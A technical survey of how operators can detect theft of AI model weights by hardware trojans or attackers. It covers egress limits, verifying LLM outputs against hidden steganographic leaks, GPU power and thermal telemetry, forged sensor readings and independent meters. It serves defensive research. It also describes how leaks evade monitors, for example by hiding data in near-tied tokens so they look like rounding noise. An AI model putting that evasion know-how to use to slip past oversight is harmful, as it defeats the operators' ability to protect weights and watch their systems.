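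### Why the egress boundary is the best place to watch

Any leak sent over the network to an outside receiver has to cross the egress boundary, whichever GPU sent it and whichever internal route it took. The leak is also a larger share of the traffic there, 100 times larger in the example than on the cluster link. The boundary equipment is usually separate from the suspect chip, and it can block connections as well as record them.

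A proxy at the boundary can also remove some hidden data if it ends each connection and opens a new one to the outside. The proxy then writes its own packet headers and sets its own packet spacing, so anything a trojan hid in the original headers goes no further. Data hidden in longer delays between whole messages can still get through.

The operator needs to draw the boundary around the machines that hold the weights. In a public cloud, the receiver might rent a server in the same building, and traffic to it would never leave the data center. Even with that boundary, the logs won't show a leak by radio or through the power supply.

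An operator can slow a theft by limiting the volume of outbound traffic. Sending out a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, and just over nine days at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 security measures. It called them preliminary and said it expected to tighten them until stealing the weights before anyone noticed became very difficult. The announcement didn't include a figure for the limit, so an outsider can't work out how long a theft would take. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to block outside connections unless staff approved them, which restricts the destination of traffic rather than its volume.

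A limit on outgoing traffic can't be lower than the legitimate traffic, which is fairly small for text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, assume that a provider sends customers one terabyte of text a day, which averages 93 megabits per second. A leak of 10 megabits per second would raise that by about 11%. If the limit were 120 megabits per second, a leak could use the spare 27 and send out a one-terabyte model in about three and a half days.

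The limit also has to apply to the whole site. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If the total leak is 10 megabits per second, each server sends only 1 kilobit per second, far below any practical limit per machine.

### Data hidden in model responses

A trojan that hid its data in the model's own answers would need no extra bytes, so volume records can't reveal it. It would also need no new destination, because the receiver would be a customer. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking content is called steganography, and a language model has many ways to do it because it can phrase the same answer differently. Filters that look for strange text can catch crude attempts, but a careful sender can choose only words that look natural.

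Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would have chosen those words. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software makes a random choice that favors high scores. In one widely used method, the software adds a random offset to each score and picks the highest total. A number called the seed determines the offsets, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same token.

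Their system works in three steps:

1. A gateway logs each prompt, each response and its seed.
2. A separate, trusted server recalculates a random selection of the responses.
3. The security team investigates responses that differ too much from what the model should have produced.

The recalculation takes less compute than the original work because the verifier already has the full response and can score every position in one pass. Rinberg and colleagues report a three- to fivefold reduction for short texts.

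However, honest servers don't reproduce every token. GPUs round the results of arithmetic, and they add numbers in an order that depends on how many requests they are handling. The order changes the rounding, which can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. In the team's experiments, this left the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide the message in those positions.

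The verifier estimates how likely it is that rounding alone produced each token. It labels the token safe if that likelihood is above a threshold. Otherwise, it labels the token suspicious if the model ranked it among its top few choices, and dangerous if not. The number of acceptable tokens limits how much data a position can carry. A choice among 8 tokens carries at most 3 bits, while a free choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17.

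The researchers tested this with 500 prompts from real chats and responses of up to 500 tokens on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the capacity of the text, which makes theft more than 200 times slower. If a terabyte of text went out daily, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit from information theory, and the researchers expect real leaks to be slower. The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 10⁻², but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is 100 times lower.

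The limit does much less to protect a small secret. If 2% of positions offer a choice between two tokens, a 500-token response can carry about 10 bits, and 26 responses can carry a 256-bit key.

Checking a small fraction of the traffic is enough to detect large leaks. A terabyte of traffic a day, at 2 kilobytes per message, is 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried hidden data, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 that did. The attacker must not be able to predict which messages the verifier will choose, or they could hide data only in the others.

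Rinberg and colleagues considered an attacker-controlled server, not a trojan in a chip. But their check depends only on the tokens, so it applies whether malicious software or a malicious circuit selected them. For a suspected trojan, the operator should group the results by GPU, as with power residuals. The replay has to run on trusted hardware, because a trojan in the verifying GPU could also alter the scores.

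The analysis assumes that the attacker has no side channels, such as timing or power. A trojan that leaked data by varying the delay before each response would pass the check because every token would be correct. Token verification can therefore supplement the other records but not replace them.

### Checking after every response

An attacker who leaks data slowly leaves little evidence in any one response, so the defender has to combine evidence from many. But checking the running total after every response adds a chance of a false alarm each time. With a 1% false-alarm rate per check, 250 independent checks on a healthy server would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time.

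*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a test that the operator can check after every response, indefinitely, with an overall false-alarm probability of at most 1%. Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the earlier paper.

The test needs a better measure than the number of mismatched tokens, because between 41% and 87% of honest responses from the four models studied contained at least one mismatch. Most of these mismatches occurred where the two leading tokens were almost level. Honest mismatches occurred at roughly 10% to 40% of such positions, but at fewer than 0.1% of positions where one token was far ahead. So the test counts only responses with a mismatch where the gap between the two leading tokens was at least a set size. It uses seven sizes at once because the defender doesn't know in advance which will be most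 revealing.

For each gap size, the researchers used 125 trusted responses to set a cautious upper limit on how often an honest response would count. The test then works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. It starts with evidence of 1 and, after each response, multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here q is the upper limit on the honest rate, A is 1 if the response counts and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the bet. The test sets λ from earlier responses only, and keeps it at zero until the rate among them has exceeded the honest rate.

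Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5, the largest bet the researchers allow at that rate. Each response that counts multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and each one that doesn't halves it. On an honest server, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5%, however long the test runs. The other half of the 1% allowance covers the risk that the limit estimated from the 125 trusted responses is too low.

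If a leak raised the rate from 10% to 50%, the evidence would grow by about 66% per response on average and reach 200 after about 10 responses. The actual test averages the evidence from the seven gap sizes, so if the leak affected only one of them, reaching 200 would take about 14 responses.

In the weaker of the two attacks the researchers tried, the attacker didn't know the seed and so couldn't tell which token the verifier would expect. These leaks carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. The test caught all of them on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest sequences of 250 responses per model. The researchers made these sequences by resampling recorded responses, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 sequences of new traffic would be.

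For comparison, they also raised an alarm whenever Rinberg and colleagues' classifier found a dangerous token. That rule missed every attack of this kind and flagged every honest sequence. The earlier paper deliberately left open how to combine evidence across tokens, so this result shows a weakness in one simple rule rather than in the scores.

An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can limit the leak to near-ties, which makes it look like rounding. The table gives the share of such leaks that the test caught within 250 responses at the highest rate tried on each model.

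| Model | Leak rate (bits per token) | Leaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The test failed on the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest responses also had more mismatches at wide gaps. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to attribute the failure to the architecture. On the other two models, the test missed leaks more often at lower leak rates. On Qwen3-32B, for instance, it caught 5.6% of leaks at 0.010 bits per token.

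The guarantee against false alarms also depends on conditions staying the same. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, or the operator updates the serving software, the honest rate may change, and the operator has to recalibrate the test.

An undetected leak could carry more data if the receiver could read more responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a customer who received a billion tokens a day would collect about 3.8 megabytes of hidden data daily. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 700 years. A 256-bit key would need about 8,500 tokens, or 17 long responses.

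## What monitoring experiments have caught and missed

The detection limits calculated so far assume well-behaved noise and a defender who chooses the right test. Several teams have tried monitoring on real hardware, but none of the experiments described here put a trojan in a data-center GPU. The teams ran software instead, such as disguised training jobs, bulk memory copies or programs that deliberately make power draw swing. How far each result applies to trojans depends on how much the software disturbed the readings and whether the detector had been given examples of it beforehand.

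### Recognizing what a GPU is doing

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) asked whether a regulator or cloud provider could detect model training on a GPU without inspecting the program. They read nine NVML values once a second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, two measures of how busy the GPU is, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and labeled each run as training, inference or other work, such as cryptocurrency mining.

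The detector cuts each record into 30-second windows and calculates 166 numbers from each, including the average power, how much the power varied and whether it repeated at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, then classifies the window as training or not. On runs not used to build it, the detector was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

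A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows. If 3.06% of them were wrongly flagged, a GPU that never trained anything would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A regulator can wait until many windows indicate training before acting, because large training runs last for weeks, but a defender trying to detect the leak of an encryption key may have only a few minutes of evidence.

Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training as other work, using 20 families of disguise over five rounds, and let the detector learn from each round before the next. After learning only from undisguised workloads, the detector missed every case of one disguise and caught 6% of another. After learning from examples of a disguise, it caught every case of that disguise. When it had learned from other disguises but not the one in the test, it averaged 92.2%. Its worst result in that setting was 42.6%, against one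 of two families of disguise whose designers had studied an earlier version of the detector. The next worst was 59.1%, against training that kept the GPU less busy.

The detector trained without any disguised examples is the closest of these cases to a trojan, since nobody has a captured trojan to train on.

The detector also had a physical advantage that it would not have against a trojan. Training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Someone hiding a training run can spread that energy over time or train less, but cannot avoid using it. A trojan has no such minimum and only has to change the power enough for its receiver to read, and the receiver may be able to average over hours. The 98.2% success rate therefore applies to detecting a large change in how a GPU works,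 and gives little indication of how well the same detector would find a ripple of a few watts.

One of the team's design choices would make a trojan harder to find. The version they propose to deploy separates AI workloads from everything else, then separates training from inference. The second step doesn't use absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so that no one can evade it by matching the levels of a different chip. It would therefore also miss a trojan that added a steady 20 watts.

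The team ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the GPU's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, the two rose and fell together, with a typical scatter of 38 watts. The plug normally recorded 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. For four of the disguises, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because they kept the computer's central processor busy, and the GPU's telemetry did not record that extra work. Apart from this check, the study assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings, and the team calls for hardware that signs them.

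In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) simulated data theft as one of six workloads on the L40S, a 350-watt data-center GPU. Rahman and Tajdari did not look for stolen data. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon recorded 20 metrics ten times a second for five minutes per workload. Their theft program repeatedly copied a one-gigabyte block from the GPU's memory to the server's main memory and did no other computation. The paper labels the program a denial-of-service attack but describes it as a simulation of model-weight theft. The test involved no trojan, and the data never left the server.

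During the copying, the GPU drew 33.6 watts and its temperature was 25 °C, both lower than at idle (44.6 watts and 29.8 °C), so an alarm for high power or heat would not have gone off. The combination of low power and outgoing PCIe traffic, which averaged 603 kilobytes per second, distinguished the copying from the other workloads.

The recorded traffic of 603 kilobytes per second is suspiciously low, because copying one gigabyte at that rate would take 28 minutes and the recording lasted only five. A copy over PCIe normally takes a fraction of a second, so either the loop hardly ran or the counter missed nearly all the traffic. The simulated inference workload sent slightly more, at 627 kilobytes per second, so traffic alone could not have separated the two.

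The low power reading is not a dependable clue either. The idle GPU probably drew more power because its clock kept changing between 0 and 1,755 megahertz, while the copying GPU's clock stayed at 210 megahertz. A real leak would also run alongside a job, when the GPU draws hundreds of watts, so power would never fall below the idle level and the defender would have to rely on the byte counts. Benda and colleagues give no false-alarm rate and concede that counters and sensors may miss "stealthy, low-footprint threats like passive data exfiltration or silent backdoors".

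### Deliberate swings in power

A leak through the power draw would look more like the subject of Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Bit2Watt*. They studied a cloud customer who makes the power of many GPUs swing rapidly to disturb the local electricity supply. They also tested whether the operator would notice, using logistic regression, a simple method that combines several measurements into one probability. They gave it four sets of data:

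- power readings alone
- power readings and other NVML values, such as utilization
- both of those plus counters from CUPTI, Nvidia's interface for profiling programs
- electromagnetic emissions picked up near the power line and the GPU's voltage regulators

Routine telemetry provided "only limited detectability", while the emissions made detection much easier. Swings hidden inside the training of a language model were harder to find than swings from a purpose-built program. The pattern became smoother with distance from the GPU, so a rack meter recorded less of it than a server meter did. The paper plots the detection rates but does not state them in its text, so the ranking of the two methods is more useful than the size of the gap between them.

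The main reason is that the customer's program could switch thousands of times a second, far too fast for a 25-millisecond averaging window to capture. Ji and colleagues list a sampling frequency of 450 hertz for NVML, but on GPUs that update their power reading ten times a second, most of those samples would be repeats.

The swings came from alternating between heavy work and near idleness, so they were probably much larger than the 20-watt wave in the earlier examples. Routine monitoring was still poor at detecting them. A trojan's modulation would be at least as hard to find if it were equally fast, and harder if it were also smaller.

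### Deliberate swings in temperature

Researchers have worked on detecting heat signals for longer, mostly on processors with many cores. In a thermal covert channel, one program warms the chip by working hard in bursts, and a second program that isn't supposed to communicate with it reads the message from a temperature sensor. *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms* (2015) first demonstrated such a channel, at 1.33 bits per second with 11% of the bits wrong.

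Early detectors looked for periodic signals. In *Detection of and Countermeasure Against Thermal Covert Channel in Many-Core Systems*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) had each core split a record of its own workload into frequencies and scan them for signs of a transmission. The method detected 97% of the attacks on average. An earlier version from 2020, listed in the research archive CPS-VO, detected 98%.

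Those rates did not hold when the signal changed slightly. In *Detection of Thermal Covert Channel Attacks Based on Classification of Components*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) shortened the bursts of heat so that the signal stayed below the alarm threshold. A detector that had previously worked well caught none of the leaks. Lowering the threshold raised its accuracy to 70% at best, in a test where half the programs were leaking. At that accuracy, it caught 80% of the leaks but also flagged 40% of the programs that were not leaking.

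Wang and colleagues then trained a neural network on the whole spectrum, from 10 to 500 hertz, and it reached 99% accuracy. The network succeeded because short bursts create extra peaks at multiples of the signal's frequency. A transmission at 50 hertz, for example, also produced peaks at 100, 150, 200 and 250 hertz, which ordinary programs did not. A defender can therefore sometimes recognize a weak signal by its pattern of peaks, even if none is unusually high.

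The 99% result depended on two conditions that are missing in a data center. The network was trained on labeled recordings of the covert channel, and the thermometers supplied a new value 1,000 times a second. DCGM Exporter collects a GPU's temperature every 30 seconds by default, 30,000 times less often, so no classifier can find peaks at 100 hertz in its log.

In 2023, González-Gómez, Cordero-Zuñiga and colleagues extended the idea to GPUs in *The First Concept and Real-world Deployment of a GPU-based Thermal Covert Channel*. They reached 8.75 bits per second on the Jetson TX2, a small embedded computer, and 1.38 bits per second on a desktop with an RTX 2070 gaming card, with fewer than 2% of the bits wrong. The existing detectors examined only the central processor, so they would have missed the channel. Both ends of the channel were ordinary software on the same machine.

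At the desktop's rate, a 256-bit key would take about three minutes to leak and a one-terabyte model about 184,000 years. A GPU typically has one thermometer for the whole device, so the sender has to heat the entire chip, which takes a lot of computation. A power record with ten readings a second would probably reveal that computation, even though the stored temperatures would not.

### Comparing with a trusted reference

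Before anyone tried to catch covert signals on running GPUs, chip testers looked for trojans by comparing a suspect chip's power draw with that of a chip known to be clean. *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (Katte and Fernandez, 2023) reviews this work, including a method that found trojans taking up less than 1.1% of a programmable chip's area, despite noise and differences between chips.

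The survey defines a test's sensitivity as the trojan's extra current as a percentage of the chip's normal current. If the trojan is smaller than about 0.1% of the circuit, the extra current is negligible. Manufacturing differences make detection harder still, since two clean chips of the same design never draw exactly the same current. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, 0.1% is 80 million transistors, far more than a leaking trojan would need.

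Testers have found two ways around this. The first is to reduce the normal current by exercising one region of the chip while keeping the others quiet or switched off, so the trojan's share of the total grows. A GPU operator could do something similar by testing cards between jobs, because one watt is 0.14% of the draw at 700 watts but 1% at 100 watts. That would catch a trojan that transmits all the time, but not one that waits for a job to start.

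The second is to measure another property of the chip as well. Chips that can run faster tend to draw more current, so a chip that draws more than its top speed predicts is suspicious, even if its current is within the normal range. An operator could similarly check a GPU's power against its temperature and clock speed.

More recent work, such as Senevirathne and colleagues' neural network, replaces the direct comparison with predictions learned from clean measurements. Other researchers still compare against a reference, but they check programs instead of chips.

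*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) monitors GPU programs using performance counters, which tally events such as executed instructions and memory reads. It divides each program into sections and compares each section with a trusted recording of the program's normal behavior. Two traces match if their correlation is above 0.8, and four mismatches in a row raise an alarm. The team tested it on the V100 and on an RTX 4060, a gaming card, using 100 trusted, 100 normal and 100 attacked recordings of each program.

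| Attack | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking a program through a memory error | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping part of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Corrupting memory by reading it intensively | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down other programs' memory access | 100% | 4% |

These figures are averages over several programs. The false-alarm rate reached 25% for a sorting program with sections so short that the profiler took fewer than 20 readings of each. Running other programs on the same GPU also reduced the average similarity between healthy recordings from 0.98 to as low as 0.90, which could cause more false alarms, according to the paper.

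All four attacks change which instructions the GPU executes or how it uses its memory, and the counters measure both. A trojan with its own circuitry does not have to execute any instructions, so the counters might not change at all. If the trojan were already transmitting when the operator made the trusted recordings, its activity would become part of the reference.

Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *eACGM*, used no trusted reference. Their system learns what is normal from recent measurements and flags events that are improbable by that standard. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on two servers with six A40 GPUs each and deliberately caused faults. The system identified network faults with 85% accuracy. For hardware anomalies, which they created by crowding several processes onto one GPU, its accuracy was 65% and it caught 60% of them.

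The 65% accuracy is worse than it sounds. The data set had about five normal samples for every anomalous one, and if the test had the same mix, a rule that always answered "normal" would be right 83% of the time. The other scores in the paper suggest that anomalies made up about 40% of the hardware test, and the same rule would then be right 58% of the time. Crowding a GPU changes its memory use, power and utilization at once, so missing 40% of such anomalies suggests that the detector would struggle to find a 20-watt ripple in power alone.

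### Planting a harmless signal

None of these studies reports how large a power signal must be for an operator to detect it in its own records during real AI work. An operator could measure this by planting harmless power patterns on its own GPUs and counting how many its detector finds.

Earlier experiments have done parts of the test. Yang and colleagues, and later McDaniel and colleagues, ran loads with a known rhythm, but on otherwise idle GPUs and to characterize the sensors. ShadowScope plants a recognizable burst of rare operations around each section of a program, but looks for the bursts in performance counters instead of power. Ji and colleagues modulated the power during the training of a language model and ran detectors on the result. For leaks hidden in model responses, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues went furthest, planting leaks at several rates and counting catches and false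 alarms, a design that would also suit tests of power monitoring.

A small program would run beside a real training or inference job and add calculations in a random on-off sequence that carries no data. The testers would keep a copy of the sequence. They would repeat the test with the program adding different amounts of power draw, such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 watts, and include many runs without the sequence. The analysts running the detector should not know which runs contain it. One group of analysts could receive the sequence, to represent a defender who has taken apart an infected chip, while the other works without it.

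The testers should measure the size of the power pattern with an outside meter on at least a few cards, because a power limit or smoothing software can make it smaller than they requested.

Every available sensor would record the same runs: the instantaneous power reading, the one-second average, the energy counter, the temperature, the 30-second log and the server or rack meter. For each sensor and each size, the testers would then move the alarm threshold from strict to lenient and plot the share of patterns found against the share of clean runs flagged. This plot is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A useless detector gives a diagonal line, because it flags runs with and without the pattern equally often.

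The formulas for independent, normal noise predict what such a plot should show. With a residual of 20 watts, one hour of data at ten readings a second and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a variance test should detect about 4% of unknown patterns of ±3 watts, about 70% at ±4 watts and nearly all at ±5 watts. If the real detector needed ±15 watts to do as well, drifting residuals, throttling and stragglers would account for the difference.

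A hundred one-hour runs at each of five sizes take 500 GPU-hours, or ten hours on 50 GPUs, and measure a 90% detection rate to within about 6 percentage points. Measuring the false alarm rate takes much longer because false alarms should be rare. If a detector raises no alarm in n independent clean runs, testers can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below about 3/n per run. With one-hour runs, confirming a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes 3,000 clean GPU-hours. Confirming a rate below one in a million takes 3 million, which a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would accumulate in 12.5 days.

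Operators could start by adding calculated patterns of extra power to clean records they already have, shrinking each one to account for the sensor's averaging. This allows thousands of trials at almost no cost, but it leaves out how extra power changes the job itself. They could then repeat the test with a few pattern sizes on real GPUs to find out how much that matters.

A pattern made by software also leaves traces that a trojan might not. The extra calculations raise the GPU's reported utilization and slow the job slightly by competing for the same circuits. A detector that uses those clues will look better than it would against a real trojan, so the main result should come from power and temperature alone.

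## Whether the readings can be trusted, and what independent sensors add

The earlier sections assume that the GPU's own power, temperature and link readings are genuine, if sometimes imprecise. But the GPU is the device that may contain the trojan, and anyone who can alter its readings on their way to the monitoring database can remove the evidence of a leak.

### Who could falsify a reading

Most research on this problem comes from people who want to check what AI companies do with their chips, so it treats the operator as the suspect, whereas here the operator is the defender. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) covers both situations because it separates cases by whether an observer can trust the GPU, the host (the server that contains it), both or neither. An operator who trusts its own servers but not the chips it bought has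 a trusted host and an untrusted GPU. If an intruder also controls the servers, the operator can trust neither.

A customer who rents GPU time has the least control. In Rahman and Tajdari's threat model, this customer runs programs on the GPU but does not control the operating system or the hardware. The customer can change what the GPU does, but not how the provider's software records it.

Someone with administrator rights on the host can replace the monitoring software, or the library it calls, and make it report any reading. Monfared and colleagues say that such a person can also reset, forge or suppress the GPU's own counters. The simplest convincing forgery is to replay a recording of the same job from a time when the GPU was working normally, because it already contains the right dips and noise. A malicious driver can also falsify readings before they reach the monitoring software,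 so even unmodified software can report false data.

Firmware already averages and scales the sensor's output, so a tampered version would only need to subtract the trojan's contribution. The manufacturer signs this firmware, so an attacker would need the signing key, a flaw in the signature check or an accomplice at the manufacturer. The code is also closed, so a buyer can't easily inspect it.

To falsify these readings, a trojan in the GPU would have to interfere in several places. On the card that Yang's team took apart, a separate chip on the board measures the current, so the trojan would have to change the figure after it reaches the GPU. To hide a power signal completely, it would have to adjust both the power reading and the energy counter in step with its transmission. To hide a network leak, it would have to keep its bytes out of the link counters. Each change requires more circuitry,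 which makes the trojan larger and harder to insert. A trojan doesn't need any of these changes if the sensor already averages its signal away.

### What a signature proves

Rahman and Tajdari list three safeguards that their detector would need if the operator were the suspect:

- a protected path for reading the counters, so that software on the host cannot change the values
- a signature on each reading, made with a key stored in the hardware
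- secure boot, which checks the monitoring software before it runs

A signature alone doesn't prevent replays, so the monitor also has to send a fresh random number with each request and require the GPU to include it in the signed reply. The monitor can then reject an old recording because it will contain the wrong number.

These safeguards can stop a malicious host or driver, and secure boot can stop altered firmware from loading. Neither stops a trojan that changes the reading before the chip signs it. The signature proves which chip sent the reading and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the reading was correct when signed.

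Nvidia (2026) introduced a fleet-monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in May. Its software agent obtains signed "measurements" from each GPU, which are fingerprints of the firmware rather than power readings. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, the service compares the firmware with reference records for approved versions. The agent collects power readings separately, as part of the recurring telemetry that, according to Nvidia's *data collection rationale*, comes from DCGM and related sources. Unless the GPU signs those readings too, an intruder on the host could change them and the firmware check would still pass.

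Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will require GPU-rental companies outside the US to install it and also plans physical inspections. Both are meant to establish where exported chips are. A chip with a foundry trojan would pass these checks because it is a genuine Nvidia chip running genuine firmware.

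Monfared and colleagues propose a test that works without the GPU's counters. The tester sends the GPU a puzzle containing a fresh random number, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the answer with an outside clock. A late answer suggests that something else is using the same circuits. This might reveal a trojan that modulates power by running extra calculations on the GPU's ordinary circuits, but not one that runs on a few hundred logic elements of its own. The puzzles use power and computing time. The researchers present the results as rough indicators, not proof.

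An operator could test the power reading in a similar way by running a load that switches on and off at random moments and checking that the reported power follows. This would catch a trojan that replays old readings, but not one that subtracts only its own power draw, so the operator also needs a meter that the chip cannot influence.

### Meters outside the chip's control

An independent sensor is a meter whose reading does not pass through the chip under suspicion. Whatever a GPU reports, the current it uses must flow through its power supply.

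Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of one H200 GPU. The coil is a flexible loop that picks up the changing magnetic field around a current, and they sampled it 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

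They also tried to disguise training as inference. The hardest case mixed small weight updates into long stretches of inference, a kind of disguise that limited Rahman and Tajdari's detector to 42.6%. Using the coil, a classifier not trained on this disguise caught 48% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during each weight update raised this to at least 98%. The rule works because training can't omit this recognizable step, and a trojan has no equivalent step.

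For detecting trojans, the coil's most useful feature is its frequency range, from 34 hertz to 30 megahertz. GPU telemetry reduces a 20-watt wave at 1,000 hertz to 0.25 watts or less, while the coil would register nearly all of it. At 12 volts, 20 watts is about 1.7 amps, which produces 83 millivolts at the probe's output. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the variation from AI work below about 20 kilohertz, so less of that variation would obscure a faster signal. However, components on the board smooth fast changes before they reach the cable.

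The coil measures slow signals poorly. If it behaves like a simple filter, it keeps about 16% of a 5.5-hertz wave, or 3.2 of 20 watts, and it does not register a steady excess at all. It therefore complements the built-in sensor but can't replace it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same kind of probe at about 200,000 readings a second. The setup has no filter to remove signals above 100 kilohertz, so they would appear at a false, lower frequency. The method compares a GPU's current with earlier recordings of permitted work. The study tests a case in which an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the reference recording, which spoils the comparison just as an active trojan would spoil ShadowScope's.

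*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that external meters can be more accurate but need dedicated equipment that doesn't scale easily to large clusters. An operator could instead move a few probes between GPUs at random. With 20 probes and a day on each GPU, checking 10,000 GPUs would take 500 days, and a trojan that rarely transmits could fail to do so on the day its GPU is tested.

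Meters on the supply also can't show which part of a chip is using the power. McDaniel and colleagues point out that even the built-in sensor on AMD's MI250X gives one figure for two computing dies. A sensor inside the chip can be more specific about location. In *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*, Wang, Panoff and colleagues (2024) covered a small encryption chip with a grid of wires and 1,296 switches. Opening and closing the switches let them form coils of different sizes and positions to measure the magnetic field over each region.

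The chip contained four trojans, three of which leaked the encryption key. The smallest took up 1.14% of the logic cells. The array detected all four within 10 milliseconds, using fewer than ten recordings. A coil directly above the trojans picked up new peaks at 48 and 84 megahertz, while a coil over another area showed hardly any change.

The grid added 5% to the chip's area and took 6.25% of the wiring capacity in its top layers. The team argues that the grid resists tampering because those layers are the easiest to inspect, and a second foundry could add them. The researchers could switch each trojan on and off and compare the results, which a buyer can't do. A buyer also can't add the grid to a finished chip. Their chip had about 29,000 logic cells and ran at 33 megahertz, so the result may not carry over to a GPU with tens of billions of transistors.

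Almusaddar and colleagues propose a lighter addition, a hardware version of ShadowScope that would raise a GPU's dynamic power use by an estimated 0.28%. However, it checks what programs do, and the foundry that makes the GPU would also make it.

### Detecting the radio signal itself

If a leak never appears in power or byte records, the defender has to measure the medium that carries it. Abdelazim and colleagues did this for Wi-Fi frames in April 2026. Their neural network runs in the receiving radio, so the transmitting chip can't alter its input. The detector used 810 milliwatts on a programmable chip.

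The detector worked on signals too weak for an eavesdropper to read reliably. For all four trojans tested, it exceeded 90% accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio at least 10 decibels lower than the eavesdropper needed for error-free reading. At the same noise level, that means a tenth of the signal power or less. An eavesdropper can close some of that gap by collecting repeated copies of the signal, as Barbaza's team did with nine.

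False alarms were common on weak connections, and at 13 decibels the network labeled about a quarter of clean frames as infected. A simpler method that learned only from clean frames averaged 66.4% accuracy, not far above guessing. A defender in a GPU hall would be closer to that second case, with no known frames to inspect and no trojan examples to learn from.

The table compares the independent sensors. Prices are missing where the sources do not give them.

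| Sensor | Speed | Coverage | Published cost | Leaks it could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogowski coil on the supply cable | 34 Hz to 30 MHz | One GPU | None | Fast power signals |
| PowerSensor3 | 20,000 readings a second | One plug-in card | Under €100 in parts | Slow and fast power signals |
| Cray meter on the server board | 10 readings a second | Each GPU package | Built in | Slow power signals |
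| Rack power strip | About one reading a second, according to Ji and colleagues | One rack | None; often already installed | Large, slow signals, or many GPUs in step |
| Another vendor's switch counters | Every 30 seconds to 5 minutes | One port | None; already installed | Extra bytes |
| Wi-Fi detector | Every frame | Transmitters in range | 810 mW of power | Known ways of hiding data in frames |
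| On-chip coil array | Up to 120 MHz | Regions of one chip | 5% of chip area | The trojan's own activity |

### When two meters disagree

Suppose an accurate outside meter measures a GPU whose own sensor reads 5% high. At 700 watts the two differ by 35 watts, and at 100 watts by only 5. The gap therefore rises and falls with the job, although neither meter has changed. The operator can remove this error by recording both meters through a range of loads and fitting a straight line:

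M = aG + b

G is the GPU's figure, M is the outside meter's, and a and b are constants for that pair. The difference that matters is what the line does not explain:

d = M − (aG + b)

If a trojan adds a wave of ±1 watt and subtracts it from the GPU's report, the outside meter still registers the wave, so it appears in d, the difference between the two readings. The ordinary workload nearly cancels in d because both meters measure the same GPU at the same moment. If d normally scatters by 5 watts, a variance test needs about 45,500 independent readings to find the wave. At ten readings a second, that takes 76 minutes, compared with 13.5 days using a baseline whose residual scatters by 20 watts.

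Agreement between the GPU's power readings and an independent meter's shows only that the GPU's readings have not been falsified. A trojan that alters the readings to hide its power use creates a disagreement. One that leaves them alone does not, but its signal stays in the log, where the operator has to look for it against a baseline. This holds only for frequencies that both meters can measure.

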